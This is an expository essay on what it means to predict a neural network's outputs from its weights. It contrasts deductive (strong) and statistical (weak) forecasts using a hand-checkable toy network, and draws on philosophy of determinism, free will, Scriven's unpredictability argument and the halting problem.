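# Strong and weak senses of predicting a system's behaviour from its internals

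## What it means to predict a model from its internals

A neural network is a mathematical function that developers fit to a task by using an algorithm to adjust a very large number of internal numbers. Chatbots, image classifiers and most other leading AI systems use neural networks. People can find out what a network will do with an input by testing it on other inputs or by examining its internal numbers. Predicting a model from its internals means forecasting its output from those numbers. Some of these predictions follow from a description that allows only one result, so they must be correct if the description is. Others rely on a pattern or a partial account of the mechanism, and can be wrong even when everything they rely on is true.

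Much of the interest in internals comes from the shortcomings of testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the world. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give one reason for this in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the computations inside networks. Two models can produce identical outputs on a test but compute them very differently, one from features that hold up elsewhere and the other from a brittle shortcut.

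### Weights, activations and outputs

A network consists of simple units, or neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. One common function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. During training, an algorithm runs the network on large quantities of data and adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. The weights normally stay fixed afterwards. Some companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download them and run the models.

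Activations are the intermediate numbers that the units produce while processing an input. They change with every input, while the weights do not. A forward pass is one run from input to output.

Most current language models use an architecture called the transformer. It takes in text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each position in the text. Every layer adds two updates to these lists. Attention carries information from one position to another. A second component, the multi-layer perceptron, works on each position separately, and Barez and colleagues write its standard form as

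W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where h is the list of numbers at that position, W₁ and W₂ are grids of weights, b₁ and b₂ are constant offsets that training also sets, and σ is the nonlinear function, ReLU in the original design. Nothing in the formula goes beyond multiplication, addition and a comparison with zero. The difficulty lies in the quantity, since a network may hold millions or even trillions of weights and each layer feeds the next.

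After the last layer, a language model has a score for every token in its vocabulary, and it converts these scores into probabilities. Software then picks the next token, either by always taking the most probable one or by sampling, which means drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. It appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again. A single forward pass therefore produces a probability distribution, and the generated text also depends on how the software picks each token.

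Inputs similar to a model's training data are in-distribution, and inputs of a different kind are out-of-distribution. The distinction matters because good performance on in-distribution inputs is poor evidence of good performance on out-of-distribution ones. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) gives the example of image classifiers, which recognise cows much more readily against grass than on a beach. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are scarce in their training data. Nguyen points out that there is no robust general test for whether an input is out-of-distribution. Rules for predicting a network's behaviour have the same problem, because they are also derived from a sample of inputs and can be applied to inputs unlike any in that sample.

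### Full access without understanding

A neural network is easier to inspect than almost anything else scientists study. Someone who has the weights can compute the output for any input, repeat the run exactly, and change any number at any step. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to being a physicist who knows every particle and force in the universe perfectly and can move atoms at will. They observe that it is still not obvious how to get from this low-level knowledge to understanding the whole system, or to predicting and controlling its behaviour. They call this the "strange paradox of interpretability".

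Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of description to identify what researchers don't know about a network. The implementation level consists of the matrix multiplications and the hardware that performs them, and researchers know essentially everything about it. The algorithmic level is the procedure those multiplications carry out and the representations it uses. The computational level is what the procedure is for. Researchers mostly lack knowledge of these last two levels, and having the weights does not provide it.

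So the paradox is milder than its name suggests. Computing a network's output for a given input is a different ability from predicting how the network will behave across inputs that nobody has tried. A table of a billion weights contains no entry for "refuses requests of this sort", so someone has to extract any such fact from the weights.

Researchers disagree somewhat about why extraction is so hard, though few would blame restricted access. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that even designers with full access to the learning process may not understand how their network learns, and suggests that intrinsic properties of the optimisation methods may be the cause. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are more hopeful. They write that experimenters can record every weight, activation and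 error value, so the central challenge is complexity, not opacity, and that complex systems often obey simple laws at a coarse scale. The analogy with physics is fair but of limited use here, because the theory they foresee mainly describes aggregate statistics, such as average error. A law of that sort could be exactly right without predicting how a model will answer a particular question.

For Nguyen, the obstacle is whether the systems themselves are intelligible. A network is software, so there is no gap between the object and its mathematical description, as there is between a planet and the equations for its orbit. But he allows that what some networks compute may have no succinct description that a person could follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture the opposite, that humans can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise well. They call this the Principle of Explanatory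 Optimism and argue that if it is false, reverse-engineering networks is intractable. The question is unsettled, though practice so far is modestly encouraging. Some developers already use internal evidence to supplement their safety evaluations, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), but it remains unclear how far the newer techniques compete with simpler ones.

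### A network small enough to check by hand

The different kinds of forecast are easiest to see in a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two units between input and output:

- h₁ = max(0, 2·x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- output = h₁ − 3·h₂

The network has the same form as the multi-layer perceptron above, with offsets of zero. Its input weights are 2, −1, 1 and −1, and its output weights are 1 and −3. An output above 0 counts as "yes", and any other output counts as "no".

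For the input (1, 0.8), h₁ = 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 and h₂ = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the output is 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6 and the answer is "yes". Anyone with the weights and the input can work this out by arithmetic before the network runs.

Imagine an observer who can read h₁ but nothing else inside the network, and who has watched 200 runs on inputs near (1, 0.8). In every run, h₁ was above 1 and the answer was "yes", so she adopts the rule "h₁ above 1 means yes". If new inputs come from the same source as the old ones, she can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rule fails less than about 1.5 per cent of the time.

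| Input | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Answer | Rule's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.8) | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | yes | yes |
| (2, 0.5) | 3.5 | 1.5 | −1 | no | yes |
| (0.7, 0.2) | 1.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 | no | yes |

The rule fails at (2, 0.5). Near (1, 0.8) the two inputs are close together, so h₂ is small and the output depends mainly on h₁. At (2, 0.5) the inputs are far apart, so h₂ is 1.5, and the output subtracts three times h₂. The observer can't detect this from her single reading, which shows h₁ at 3.5, far above the threshold.

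In the last row, at (0.7, 0.2), the answer is "no" even though h₁ is 1.2, the same value it had at (1, 0.8), where the answer was "yes". No rule based on h₁ alone can predict both answers correctly, because it would have to give the same answer for both inputs.

### Strong and weak prediction

A prediction is strong if someone validly derives it from a specification that makes the outcome necessary. It is weak if its grounds could all hold without the predicted outcome occurring, however reliable the prediction is. For the input (1, 0.8), the arithmetic gives a strong prediction of "yes". The observer's rule also predicts "yes" for that input, but the prediction is weak because her reading of 1.2 and her 200 runs would be unchanged if the input were (0.7, 0.2), where the answer is not "yes".

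These names are a convenience, and other authors use similar words for other things. *Strong Determinism* (2022), a work on the laws of physics, defines a "strong prediction" as one that needs only the fundamental laws, with no information about the state of the universe at any time. It calls a deduction from the laws together with such a state a "conditional prediction". The arithmetic above is closer to a conditional prediction, because it needs an input as well as the weights. In *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part II*, strong predictability is a formal relation between two physical computers and implies weak predictability. Under the definitions used here, however, no forecast is both strong and weak on the same grounds.

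A strong prediction of the small network's answer must meet two separate conditions. The forecaster's information must determine the answer, and the forecast must follow validly from that information, so that the forecast cannot be false if the information is true. The observer fails the first condition, because h₁ = 1.2 is compatible with either answer. Someone with all the weights and the input meets it but can still fail the second. Suppose he forgets the factor of 3 and computes h₁ − h₂. At (1, 0.8) he gets 1.0 and forecasts "yes", which is correct, but his reasoning does not establish it. The same mistake at (2, 0.5) gives 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 and another forecast of "yes", which is wrong. Only the information a forecast actually relies on counts as its grounds, so a person who has every weight but consults only the observer's rule is making a weak prediction.

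Physicists and philosophers have long drawn a related distinction between determinism and predictability. *Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?* explains that in a deterministic system, the present state and a formula give the later state in principle, while prediction also requires someone to measure the state precisely enough and carry out the computation. Predictability therefore depends partly on the observer. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) notes that one observer may be able to predict a system that another cannot, and the little network is an example. "Strong" and "weak" describe a forecast together with its grounds, so we can't sensibly ask whether the network itself is strongly predictable without saying what the forecaster is relying on.

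Whether a prediction is strong also depends on what it predicts. From h₁ = 1.2 and the formula for the output, the observer could deduce that the output will be at most 1.2, because h₂ is never negative. That would be a strong prediction of a bound, but not of the answer. If h₁ were 0, she could deduce the answer "no" without seeing h₂, because the output would be zero or less. Partial information sometimes determines a result completely, which makes proofs over whole ranges of inputs possible.

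Chance calls for a similar adjustment. Suppose the network converted its output z into a probability using the logistic formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and then drew its answer at random, instead of answering "yes" whenever z is positive. For z = 0.6, the probability of "yes" is about 0.65. A complete specification leaves only one possible outcome or one possible probability distribution, so here it would fix that probability. "The probability of yes is 0.65" would therefore be a strong prediction, while "The next answer will be yes" would be a weak one unless the specification also included the result of the draw.

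Nguyen similarly distinguishes predicting deductively, through formal analysis, from predicting inductively, from regularities found in experiments. The strength of a prediction is separate from its accuracy. If the network only ever received inputs near (1, 0.8), the observer's rule might never fail, but it would still be weak, because a perfect record does not rule out a failure at (0.7, 0.2). Strong predictions can fail too. If a careful forecaster has a faulty copy of the weights, with −2 in place of −3, then at (2, 0.5) she will compute 3.5 − 3 = 0.5 and validly deduce "yes", but the network will answer "no". Her prediction fails because the specification was false, and the necessity in a strong prediction covers only the step from specification to outcome.

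## Why a complete specification makes the output necessary

The claim that a complete specification makes an output necessary has a short proof, and the two-unit network is enough to show it. Call the specification S, the rules of operation L and the outcome E. S gives the network's weights and the input (1, 0.8). L consists of the formulas for the units and the output, plus the rule that an output above 0 counts as "yes". E is the network's answering "yes". The proof runs:

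1. Suppose that S and L are both true.
2. Then h₁ = 1.2 and h₂ = 0.2, so the output is 0.6. That is above 0, so the network answers "yes".
3. So if S and L are true, E is true.
4. Step 2 used only S, L and arithmetic. E therefore holds in every possible situation in which S and L hold, whatever else is true there.

Step 4 states a conditional necessity. Logicians write □ for "necessarily" and → for "if … then", which gives

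□((S and L) → E)

If S and L are in fact true, the forecaster can assert E without the condition. She can't assert □E, which would mean that the network answers "yes" in every possible situation. For that she would also need □(S and L), but S could have been false. Someone could have entered (2, 0.5), and the network would have answered "no".

### Where the "must" belongs

In □((S and L) → E), "necessarily" applies to the whole conditional. Applying it only to E gives a different statement, (S and L) → □E, which is false for the small network. English speakers confuse the two because they tend to put "must" in the second half of a sentence, as in "if the weights and the input are these, the network must answer yes".

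Swartz (1997), in *Lecture Notes on Free Will and Determinism*, gives the example of his brother Paul, who has two sons and a daughter. Most people would agree that if Paul has two sons and a daughter, he "has to have at least two children". Yet it would be absurd to conclude that Paul was bound to have any, since he might have had none. The necessity lies in the link between the two facts about his family. Swartz therefore moves "has to" to the front of the sentence, so that it applies to the whole conditional and not just the second half.

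A neural network's answer could have been different if the developer had trained the network on other data or the user had typed something else. Someone who sees the same weights give the same answer to the same prompt a thousand times may overlook this and conclude that no other answer was ever possible.

### High probability and correct guesses

In a weak prediction, the output is not necessary even given the evidence. Suppose that evidence K gives output E a probability of 0.999. There is then a 0.001 probability that E is false even though K is true, and about one in every 1,000 forecasts of this quality will be wrong. Better evidence might raise the probability of E to 0.999999, but failure would still be possible.

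The difference becomes obvious when someone combines forecasts. If S and L entail each of 1,000 answers, they entail all 1,000 together. If K gives each answer a probability of 0.999 and the errors are independent, the probability that all 1,000 forecasts are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The philosopher Carl Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science*, calls this property of statistical explanation "nonconjunctiveness" and treats it as one of the fundamental differences from deductive explanation.

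A correct forecast doesn't make its outcome necessary either. Swartz imagines a group of people in 1975 who each predict a different year for the killing of John Lennon. The one who picks 1980 is right, but his being right doesn't force anyone to fire a gun five years later. The killing makes the prediction true. Nobody can know a falsehood, so it is necessary that if someone knows you will do something, you will do it. Inferring that your doing it is necessary is a scope error. Swartz finds this error in a familiar argument against free will, which says that if someone knows you will do something, you must do it, so you have no choice.

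Every correct forecast, even a lucky guess, comes with a conditional necessity: necessarily, if the forecast of "yes" is correct, the answer is "yes". This doesn't help a forecaster, because she can't tell whether the forecast is correct without already knowing the answer. S and L are useful because neither mentions the answer, and she can establish both before the network runs.

### Laplace's intelligence

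The best-known version of the argument concerns the whole universe. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the positions of all things at one instant, and was powerful enough to analyse these data. He wrote that "nothing would be uncertain" to this intelligence, and that it would see the future as clearly as the past. Here S is the state of the universe at a moment, and L is the laws of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives a similar modern definition, in which a world is deterministic if its state at one time, together with its laws, logically entails its state at all other times, or at least all later ones.

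Keil (2008), in *Determinism*, points out that Laplace merged a claim about what is the case, that the future is fixed, with a claim about what someone can know, that the future could be predicted. Bishop, in *Determinism and Indeterminism*, describes the first claim without mentioning a predictor. For him the core of determinism is "unique evolution", meaning that a given state always has the same history before and after it, just as a film started from the same frame always shows the same pictures.

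According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, determinism and predictability are "simply not logically connected at all" for human beings and other finite predictors. An outcome can be fixed by deterministic laws and still be unpredictable. A billiard ball on an idealised table obeys such laws, but if the table has a convex obstacle, two shots that start in almost the same direction soon follow very different paths, so a tiny error in measuring the initial direction ruins the forecast. The encyclopedia adds that mathematical work has convincingly shown that no intelligence inside a world like ours could have the computing power to predict that world's actual future. Outcomes can also be predictable without being fixed. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, even the fullest description of a radium atom doesn't determine when it will decay, yet physicists predict half-lives to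 many decimal places.

That conclusion concerns predictability in the ordinary sense, which includes weak prediction. Strong prediction does imply determination, since anyone who validly derives E from S and L has shown that S and L settle E. The reverse doesn't hold, because S and L can settle an outcome that nobody manages to derive.

### Hempel's two models

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) later gave the derivation a standard form. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, they analyse an explanation as an argument from statements of particular conditions and general laws to a description of the event. One of their examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury first drops because the glass warms and expands first, and then rises because mercury expands more than glass for the same rise in temperature.

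Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements for explaining an event. E, the description of the event, must follow logically from the premises. The premises must include general laws that the derivation needs, be testable by observation or experiment, and be true. Hempel and Oppenheim apply the same analysis to prediction, calling the argument an explanation if E is derived after the event and a prediction if it is derived beforehand.

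Strong prediction, as defined here, requires a valid argument but not true premises, since a forecaster with a faulty copy of the weights can still reason validly. Similarly, Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, calls an argument of the right form a "potential explanation" even if its premises are false, and reserves "true explanation" for those with true premises.

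"Deductive-nomological" is Hempel's term for explanation by deduction from laws. Salmon (1971) stresses in *Statistical Explanation* that the 1948 paper never claimed that all scientific explanations work this way. Hempel distinguishes an inductive mode of explanation and prediction, and later calls the explanatory version "inductive-statistical". In that version, a statistical law makes E highly probable without entailing it. A forecast of "yes" from the rule "h₁ above 1 means yes" has this form, and the 200 earlier runs are the evidence for the statistical law.

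Some explanations look deductive but leave out part of what the deduction needs. A burst tyre may explain why a car overturned, but Hempel and Oppenheim observe that nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre and the car's high speed alone. Hempel likens a causal claim that leaves its background conditions unstated to a promissory note. "Stoppage of the heart causes death" holds only if nobody connects a heart-lung machine. A claim that one component makes a language model refuse certain requests usually depends on a similar condition, that the rest of the network is behaving normally. Until someone specifies what "normally" means, the claim supports only weak predictions.

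### Complete for which claim?

A specification is complete for a particular claim if the claim is true however someone fills in the missing details. Suppose a forecaster knows the small network's weights and rules, but all she knows about the input is that x₂ is larger than x₁ and smaller than twice x₁. Then x₁ − x₂ is negative, so h₂ = 0, and 2·x₁ − x₂ is positive, so h₁ and the output are positive. She can deduce the answer "yes" for all of these infinitely many inputs, so her description is complete for the answer. It is incomplete for the exact output, which is 0.5 for the input (1, 1.5) and 0.8 for (1, 1.2).

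Further true information could overturn a weak forecast but not a strong one, which gives one way to test whether a forecast is strong. If S and L entail "yes", adding another fact doesn't change that. But an observer who knows only that h₁ is 1.2 may reasonably make the weak forecast "yes", and she should switch to "no" when she learns that h₂ is 0.5, because the output is then 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3.

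For physical events, completeness is much harder to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Mary, who stays outside a little longer because the star Sirius catches her eye. The starlight entered the solar system only about a day earlier, so a complete description of the solar system a month before would not entail that she stayed. If nothing travels faster than light, the description would have to cover a sphere with a radius of one light-month. The philosopher Jenann Ismael argues that even a description of the whole universe needs an "and nothing else" clause, to rule out interference from anything the description leaves out.

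Coarser claims are sometimes easier to settle. Keil notes that randomness at the quantum level may average out at larger scales, so a system could be deterministic under a coarse description even if events are fundamentally indeterministic. This may be why engineers can treat a computer chip as deterministic whether or not physicists agree about quantum mechanics.

The small network's specification also needs an "and nothing else" clause, because the arithmetic gives 0.6 only if nobody changes an activation during the forward pass. A full-sized model's specification has to include much more than its weights and prompt.

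### Mathematical rules and laws of nature

In one sense, the small network's result is necessary without any condition. Let f be the function that its weights and rules define. Then f(1, 0.8) = 0.6 is a truth of arithmetic and could not have been false. This does not repeat the scope error, because the weights are now part of the definition of f, and different weights would define a different function. But a particular computer might not have been running f, or might not have received the input (1, 0.8). For example, an engineer might have loaded the wrong file.

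A calculation about f alone would fail the requirement that premises be testable, because no experiment can test whether f(1, 0.8) is 0.6. A forecast about a computer is testable, and it depends on what Bishop calls the faithful model assumption, that a mathematical model accurately represents the physical system. There is excellent evidence that this holds for working computers, but it is still an assumption about a physical object.

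Laws of nature connect one physical state of the computer to the next, and philosophers disagree about what kind of necessity these laws have. On one view, laws make things happen (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such laws "pushy explainers"). Humeans hold that laws are the best system for summarising everything that happens, so the laws depend on the events. Others, including Nancy Cartwright, deny that there are any universal, exceptionless laws.

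The dispute over what laws are does not affect □((S and L) → E), which is true by logic alone. It matters when someone drops the laws, L, and claims that the state of the chip, S, alone made the output, E, inevitable. Someone who thinks laws govern events means that the laws forced the output to follow from that state. A Humean who makes the same claim means that the output follows from the state together with a summary of all events, including this output.

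Physical laws may also leave more than one outcome open. The philosopher John Norton describes a ball resting at the top of a frictionless dome of a certain shape. Newton's laws apparently allow the ball to stay there forever or to start sliding at any moment in any direction. Some philosophers doubt that the dome is a proper Newtonian system. In arithmetic, however, every sum and product has exactly one value, so a function built from sums, products and comparisons can't have two possible outputs for the same input.

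### When the system samples at random

If software draws the answer at random, the same proof goes through with a different conclusion. In the earlier example, where the logistic formula turns a score of 0.6 into a probability, it becomes

□((S and L) → the probability of "yes" is about 0.65)

The specification makes only the distribution necessary, so a single "no" doesn't refute this prediction. Ten in a row wouldn't refute it either, though they would be a good reason to suspect an error in S. But if the software sets a token's probability to zero, we can make a strong prediction that the token will not appear, and one appearance would show that the specification was false.

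Besides the two types above, Hempel recognises "deductive-statistical" explanation, which covers conclusions of this sort. In it, the conclusion is a statistical statement that follows deductively. Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, later proposed a deductive model for probabilistic cases as well.

It is less clear whether 0.65 is a genuine chance. Computers usually draw from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic procedure whose results look random. If S also included the generator's starting state, S and L would entail the answer itself. Some philosophers conclude that a deterministic world contains no objective chances strictly between zero and one. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Humean accounts, including Barry Loewer's, on which deterministic and probabilistic laws can both hold because the best summary of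 events can include both.

### Could it have done otherwise?

The quickest argument that a strongly predictable person or model could not have done otherwise makes the scope error, because □E does not follow from □((S and L) → E). The strongest argument for incompatibilism, the view that free will and determinism can't both exist, is the consequence argument, which doesn't depend on that mistake. In Bishop's informal version, if determinism is true, a person's acts are consequences of the laws of nature and of events in the remote past. Neither the laws nor what happened before her birth is up to her, so their consequences, including what she is doing now, are not up to her either.

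The argument relies on the principle that if something is not up to her, and it necessarily leads to a second thing, then the second thing isn't up to her either. The conditional necessity that makes a prediction strong is therefore a premise of the argument, but the conclusion also needs this principle and the two claims about the past and the laws. The argument does not claim that her act is necessary in itself.

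Compatibilists hold that free will and determinism can coexist, and nearly 60 per cent of professional philosophers in a recent survey described themselves as compatibilists. They disagree about where the argument fails. Swartz rejects the claim that the laws are not up to us. He thinks laws are simply true descriptions of the world, so a person who raises her arm makes one universal description true, and would have made a different one true if she had kept it down. He admits that most philosophers probably don't share this view. It also seems to require that a person could have acted so that, say, Maxwell's equations would not have been laws, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls intuitively unpalatable.

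Other compatibilists question whether the past has a special role. In the deterministic theories of fundamental physics, later states fix earlier ones just as earlier states fix later ones, so the past has no special power to constrain the present. This weakens the idea that the past controls us, although it doesn't show that anything before our birth is up to us.

Whether someone could have done otherwise depends largely on what we hold fixed. According to Keil, philosophers widely agree that determinism excludes the ability to act otherwise under the same circumstances. If the circumstances include every weight, the whole input and everything else in a complete specification, a strongly predicted output had no alternative, because of what "complete" means. Christian List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that this is the wrong level of detail for asking whether a system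 could have done otherwise.

List holds that a system has free will if it is an intentional agent (one that acts on states such as beliefs and desires), has alternative possibilities to choose from, and has causal control, meaning that those beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. A description of an AI system at this level leaves out its billions of binary operations, so many different low-level states fit the same description. If some of these states lead to one action and some to another, both actions are possible for the agent, even though each low-level state leads to only one. The small network is not an agent, but both of its answers are similarly compatible with the reading h₁ = 1.2.

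An incompatibilist will object that this confuses ignorance with possibility, since the observer who sees only h₁ is missing a fact that determines the outcome. List answers that we should accept the agent-level description, with its alternatives, when it explains the system's behaviour better than the low-level one does. A chess computer and a thermostat don't qualify, because mechanical explanations of them work just as well and are arguably simpler. The objection still has some force, since an explanation can be useful without giving a system an ability it would otherwise lack. But List offers his definition as a practical one, meant to capture what judges look for when they distinguish a planned crime from harm caused while sleepwalking.

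On this account, a deterministic algorithm doesn't rule out free will. Random sampling would make other outputs possible, but it would not give the model's beliefs and goals any more control over which one appeared. Free will doesn't require unpredictability either. List dislikes alcoholic drinks and always orders something else in restaurants, so his friends can predict his order, but he is still choosing. Their predictions are weak, since he could surprise them. His argument about levels also covers strong predictions, because it allows the low-level processes to be fully deterministic.

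List claims only that some AI systems may have free will, to the extent that viewing them as choosing agents best explains their behaviour. Research on a model's internals could therefore change whether that model counts as having free will. Recomputing an output from billions of weights yields a strong prediction, but not an explanation that people could use in place of one about beliefs and goals. A short mechanical account of why the model answers as it does would compete with the explanation about beliefs and goals and, for the behaviour it covered, would weaken the evidence that the model was choosing.

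## Where a complete specification still does not yield a forecast

An outcome can follow from a complete specification even if no one can forecast it. Announcing the forecast may change the outcome, deriving the outcome may take as long as the process itself, or the specification may be too long for a person to use. Some of these obstacles matter little for a neural network, because a forecaster can have its exact weights and input.

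### A device that defeats its forecaster

Suppose a device reads a forecast p of its own output, where p is 0 or 1, and prints 1 − p. Either forecast will be wrong, because a correct one would have to satisfy p = 1 − p, and the only solution is p = ½, which the device never prints. This device can be built from a single ReLU unit with a weight of −1 and an offset of 1, which computes max(0, 1 − p) and so gives the right output for both forecasts.

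A bystander who hears the announcement can predict the output every time, so the device is not random. The forecaster's trouble comes from the way its output depends on what she announces. A two-valued output can depend on a two-valued forecast in only four ways:

| Device | Output after forecast 0 | Output after forecast 1 | Announcements that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
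| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copies the forecast | 0 | 1 | both |
| Reverses the forecast | 1 | 0 | neither |

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that people can behave like the reversing device even when nobody tells them the forecast. In his theorem, a predictor P tries to infer from some information what a chooser C will do. C values surprising P more than the difference in value between the best and worst options. C also knows P's information and has the time and computing power to work out everything it implies before choosing.

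Suppose the information implies a true forecast that C will take option A. P is rational, so P infers this. C works out that P has inferred it and takes a different option, which makes the forecast false. Scriven concludes that the information implies either a false forecast or none.

Keeping the forecast secret doesn't protect the predictor P, because the chooser C can recompute it. P's actions can also reveal the forecast. In Scriven's example, an insurance agent refuses to cover a driver with a bad record. The refusal reveals that the agent expects another accident, so the driver may take more care. Even a chooser who can't work out the forecast can pick at random among n options, which leaves P with a 1 in n chance of being right.

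Scriven inferred that determinism can't mean that every event is predictable in principle, only that we can explain every event afterwards. But his claim that the information implies no true forecast goes too far. The proof assumes that P and C both finish working out what the information implies. If the information is complete, it describes both of them, so P has to work out C's calculation, which includes P's calculation, which includes C's. At least one of them must stop before finishing. The complete information implies who stops and what C then does, although P can't derive C's choice in time.

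To describe this situation, philosophers distinguish external predictors, who stand outside the system and can't affect it, from embedded predictors, who are part of it. Suppose the forecaster facing the reversing device announces 0 whenever she can't find a correct answer. An external predictor who knows this can deduce that she will announce 0 and the device will print 1. The forecaster can deduce this too, and her private conclusion is a strong prediction. But if she announced 1 to the device, it would print 0.

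### Laplace's intelligence meets the device

In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) asks what would happen if Laplace's intelligence had to reveal its forecasts to a box that flashes red when told "green" and green when told "red". Determinism seems to guarantee the intelligence will be right, but the box's wiring seems to guarantee it will be wrong.

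Part of Ismael's answer is that nothing inside the universe could know what Laplace's intelligence knows. No observer can establish the "and nothing else" clause by recording more events. In relativity, some of the events that settle what happens tomorrow are also too distant for any signal from them to have reached the observer today, as with the starlight that delayed Mary. Ismael concludes that information about the total state of the universe is, in effect, information from the future. Giving it to the box would create the same kind of loop as a time traveller who sets out to kill his own grandfather. This part of the answer assumes a reading of relativity in which distant events are no more settled than future ones, but someone who rejects that reading could still accept the rest.

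The rest of the answer concerns interference, which applies directly to neural networks. A box on a table is simple enough for a forecaster to know everything relevant about it, but she still fails to predict the colour because her forecast is one of its causes. She must first predict her own prediction, and each answer forces her to revise it. Ismael argues that this difficulty arises whenever every route from the data to the outcome passes through the forecast. A forecast has a negligible effect on the tides in New Zealand, but it can change who turns out to vote in an election.

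### Forecasts in the prompt

A language model can react to a forecast if someone puts it in the prompt. Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether a model will recommend plan A or plan B, and might add the sentence "Experts expect you to recommend A" to the prompt. Adding it changes the input, so a strong prediction for the original prompt doesn't cover the new one, but she can compute the model's answer to each version separately. If the model recommends A after reading that sentence, the forecast in the prompt is correct. If the model always recommends the plan the sentence doesn't name, no forecast in the prompt will be correct, but she can still record the right answer where the model won't see it.

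If she leaves the forecast out of the prompt, the difficulty disappears, because nothing she writes down elsewhere changes the model's answer to the original prompt. The exception is a model that, like Scriven's chooser, can recover the forecast for itself. The model might find a published forecast on the web or be able to run a copy of itself. A program could instruct the model to run a copy on the same prompt and then give the opposite answer. The copy would get the same instruction and start another copy, and so on. On a real computer, the chain ends when time or memory runs out, and the answer depends on where it ends. A copy with less time left than the original is in a different situation, so it is not an exact copy.

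Forecasts of probabilities are harder to defeat. If the system's actual probability varies continuously with the announced one, at least one announcement must be correct, because a continuous curve from one end of the scale to the other has to cross the line where the two are equal. Scriven thought a contrary chooser could falsify these forecasts just as easily by doing something (100 − r) per cent of the time when the forecast is r per cent, but this rule makes the forecast true at r = 50. To defeat every announcement, the actual probability has to jump at some point as the announced one changes. For example, the system could always act when the announced probability is 50 per cent or less and never act otherwise.

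### The halting problem

Computer scientists know a version of the reversing device from Alan Turing's halting problem, which asks for a method of telling whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. *Undecidability everywhere?* goes through the standard proof that no program can do this:

1. Suppose a program called PREDICT always gives the right answer for any program and any input.
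2. Write a program D that takes the text of a program A and uses PREDICT to find out whether A would halt if its input were its own text.
3. Make D do the reverse. If PREDICT answers "halts", D runs forever, and if PREDICT answers "runs forever", D halts.
4. Run D on its own text. It halts if PREDICT answers that it won't, and runs forever if PREDICT answers that it will halt. Either way PREDICT is wrong, so no such program exists.

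D contains its own forecaster, so nobody has to reveal a forecast to it. *Undecidability everywhere?* concludes that if a physical device can carry out any computation, some propositions about its future are provably undecidable. *Physical unknowables* adds that provable unpredictability requires determinism, because formal proofs need a system that follows exact rules.

The theorem hardly limits forecasts of an ordinary chatbot's answer. A forward pass always ends, and so does a generated text with a maximum length. Even without a maximum, whether the text ends is decidable in principle if the software feeds the network only the last 1,000 tokens and always picks the most probable next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible sequences of 1,000 tokens, so the model must eventually stop or start repeating itself, though no computer could run through them all. The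 question becomes undecidable if the model can write to an external memory of unlimited size. Even then, the theorem rules out only a single method that works for every program and input, not a proof about a particular model.

The proof also does not stop one system from predicting another. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* argues that Alice could predict Bob with only slightly more computing power than he has. In an exact analogue from computer science, a program that takes n²·⁰⁰⁰¹ steps can simulate any program that takes n². But according to *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, every universal predictor is too slow for some tasks, including predicting its own actions.

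### When the derivation is as long as the process

Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility concerns cases where nobody is trying to make the forecast fail. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram argues that a person with all the necessary information may still have to go through almost as many steps as the system itself to find out what it does. His examples are cellular automata, rows of coloured cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. Of the three rules he compares, two produce repeating patterns, so anyone can work out a distant step without tracing the ones before it, but the third appears to allow no such shortcut.

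A forecaster can know a digital network's weights and input exactly, because they have finitely many digits, but she may still have to do a great deal of arithmetic to predict the output. In chaotic systems, such as the billiard table, the difficulty comes instead from imprecise measurement.

Critics have found computational irreducibility hard to define. *Free agency and determinism* (2021) notes that Wolfram gives no exact definition, and that it is unclear how many functions satisfy a formal definition proposed later. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) objects that the simple version, in which the only way to reach step n is through all the earlier steps, is too strict. A slightly different sequence of steps might lead to the same result, and we would still want to call the system irreducible. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) adds that Wolfram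 doesn't seem to say whether irreducibility means that no shortcut exists or only that none is known. The distinction matters for neural networks because failing to find a shortcut is weak evidence that there isn't one.

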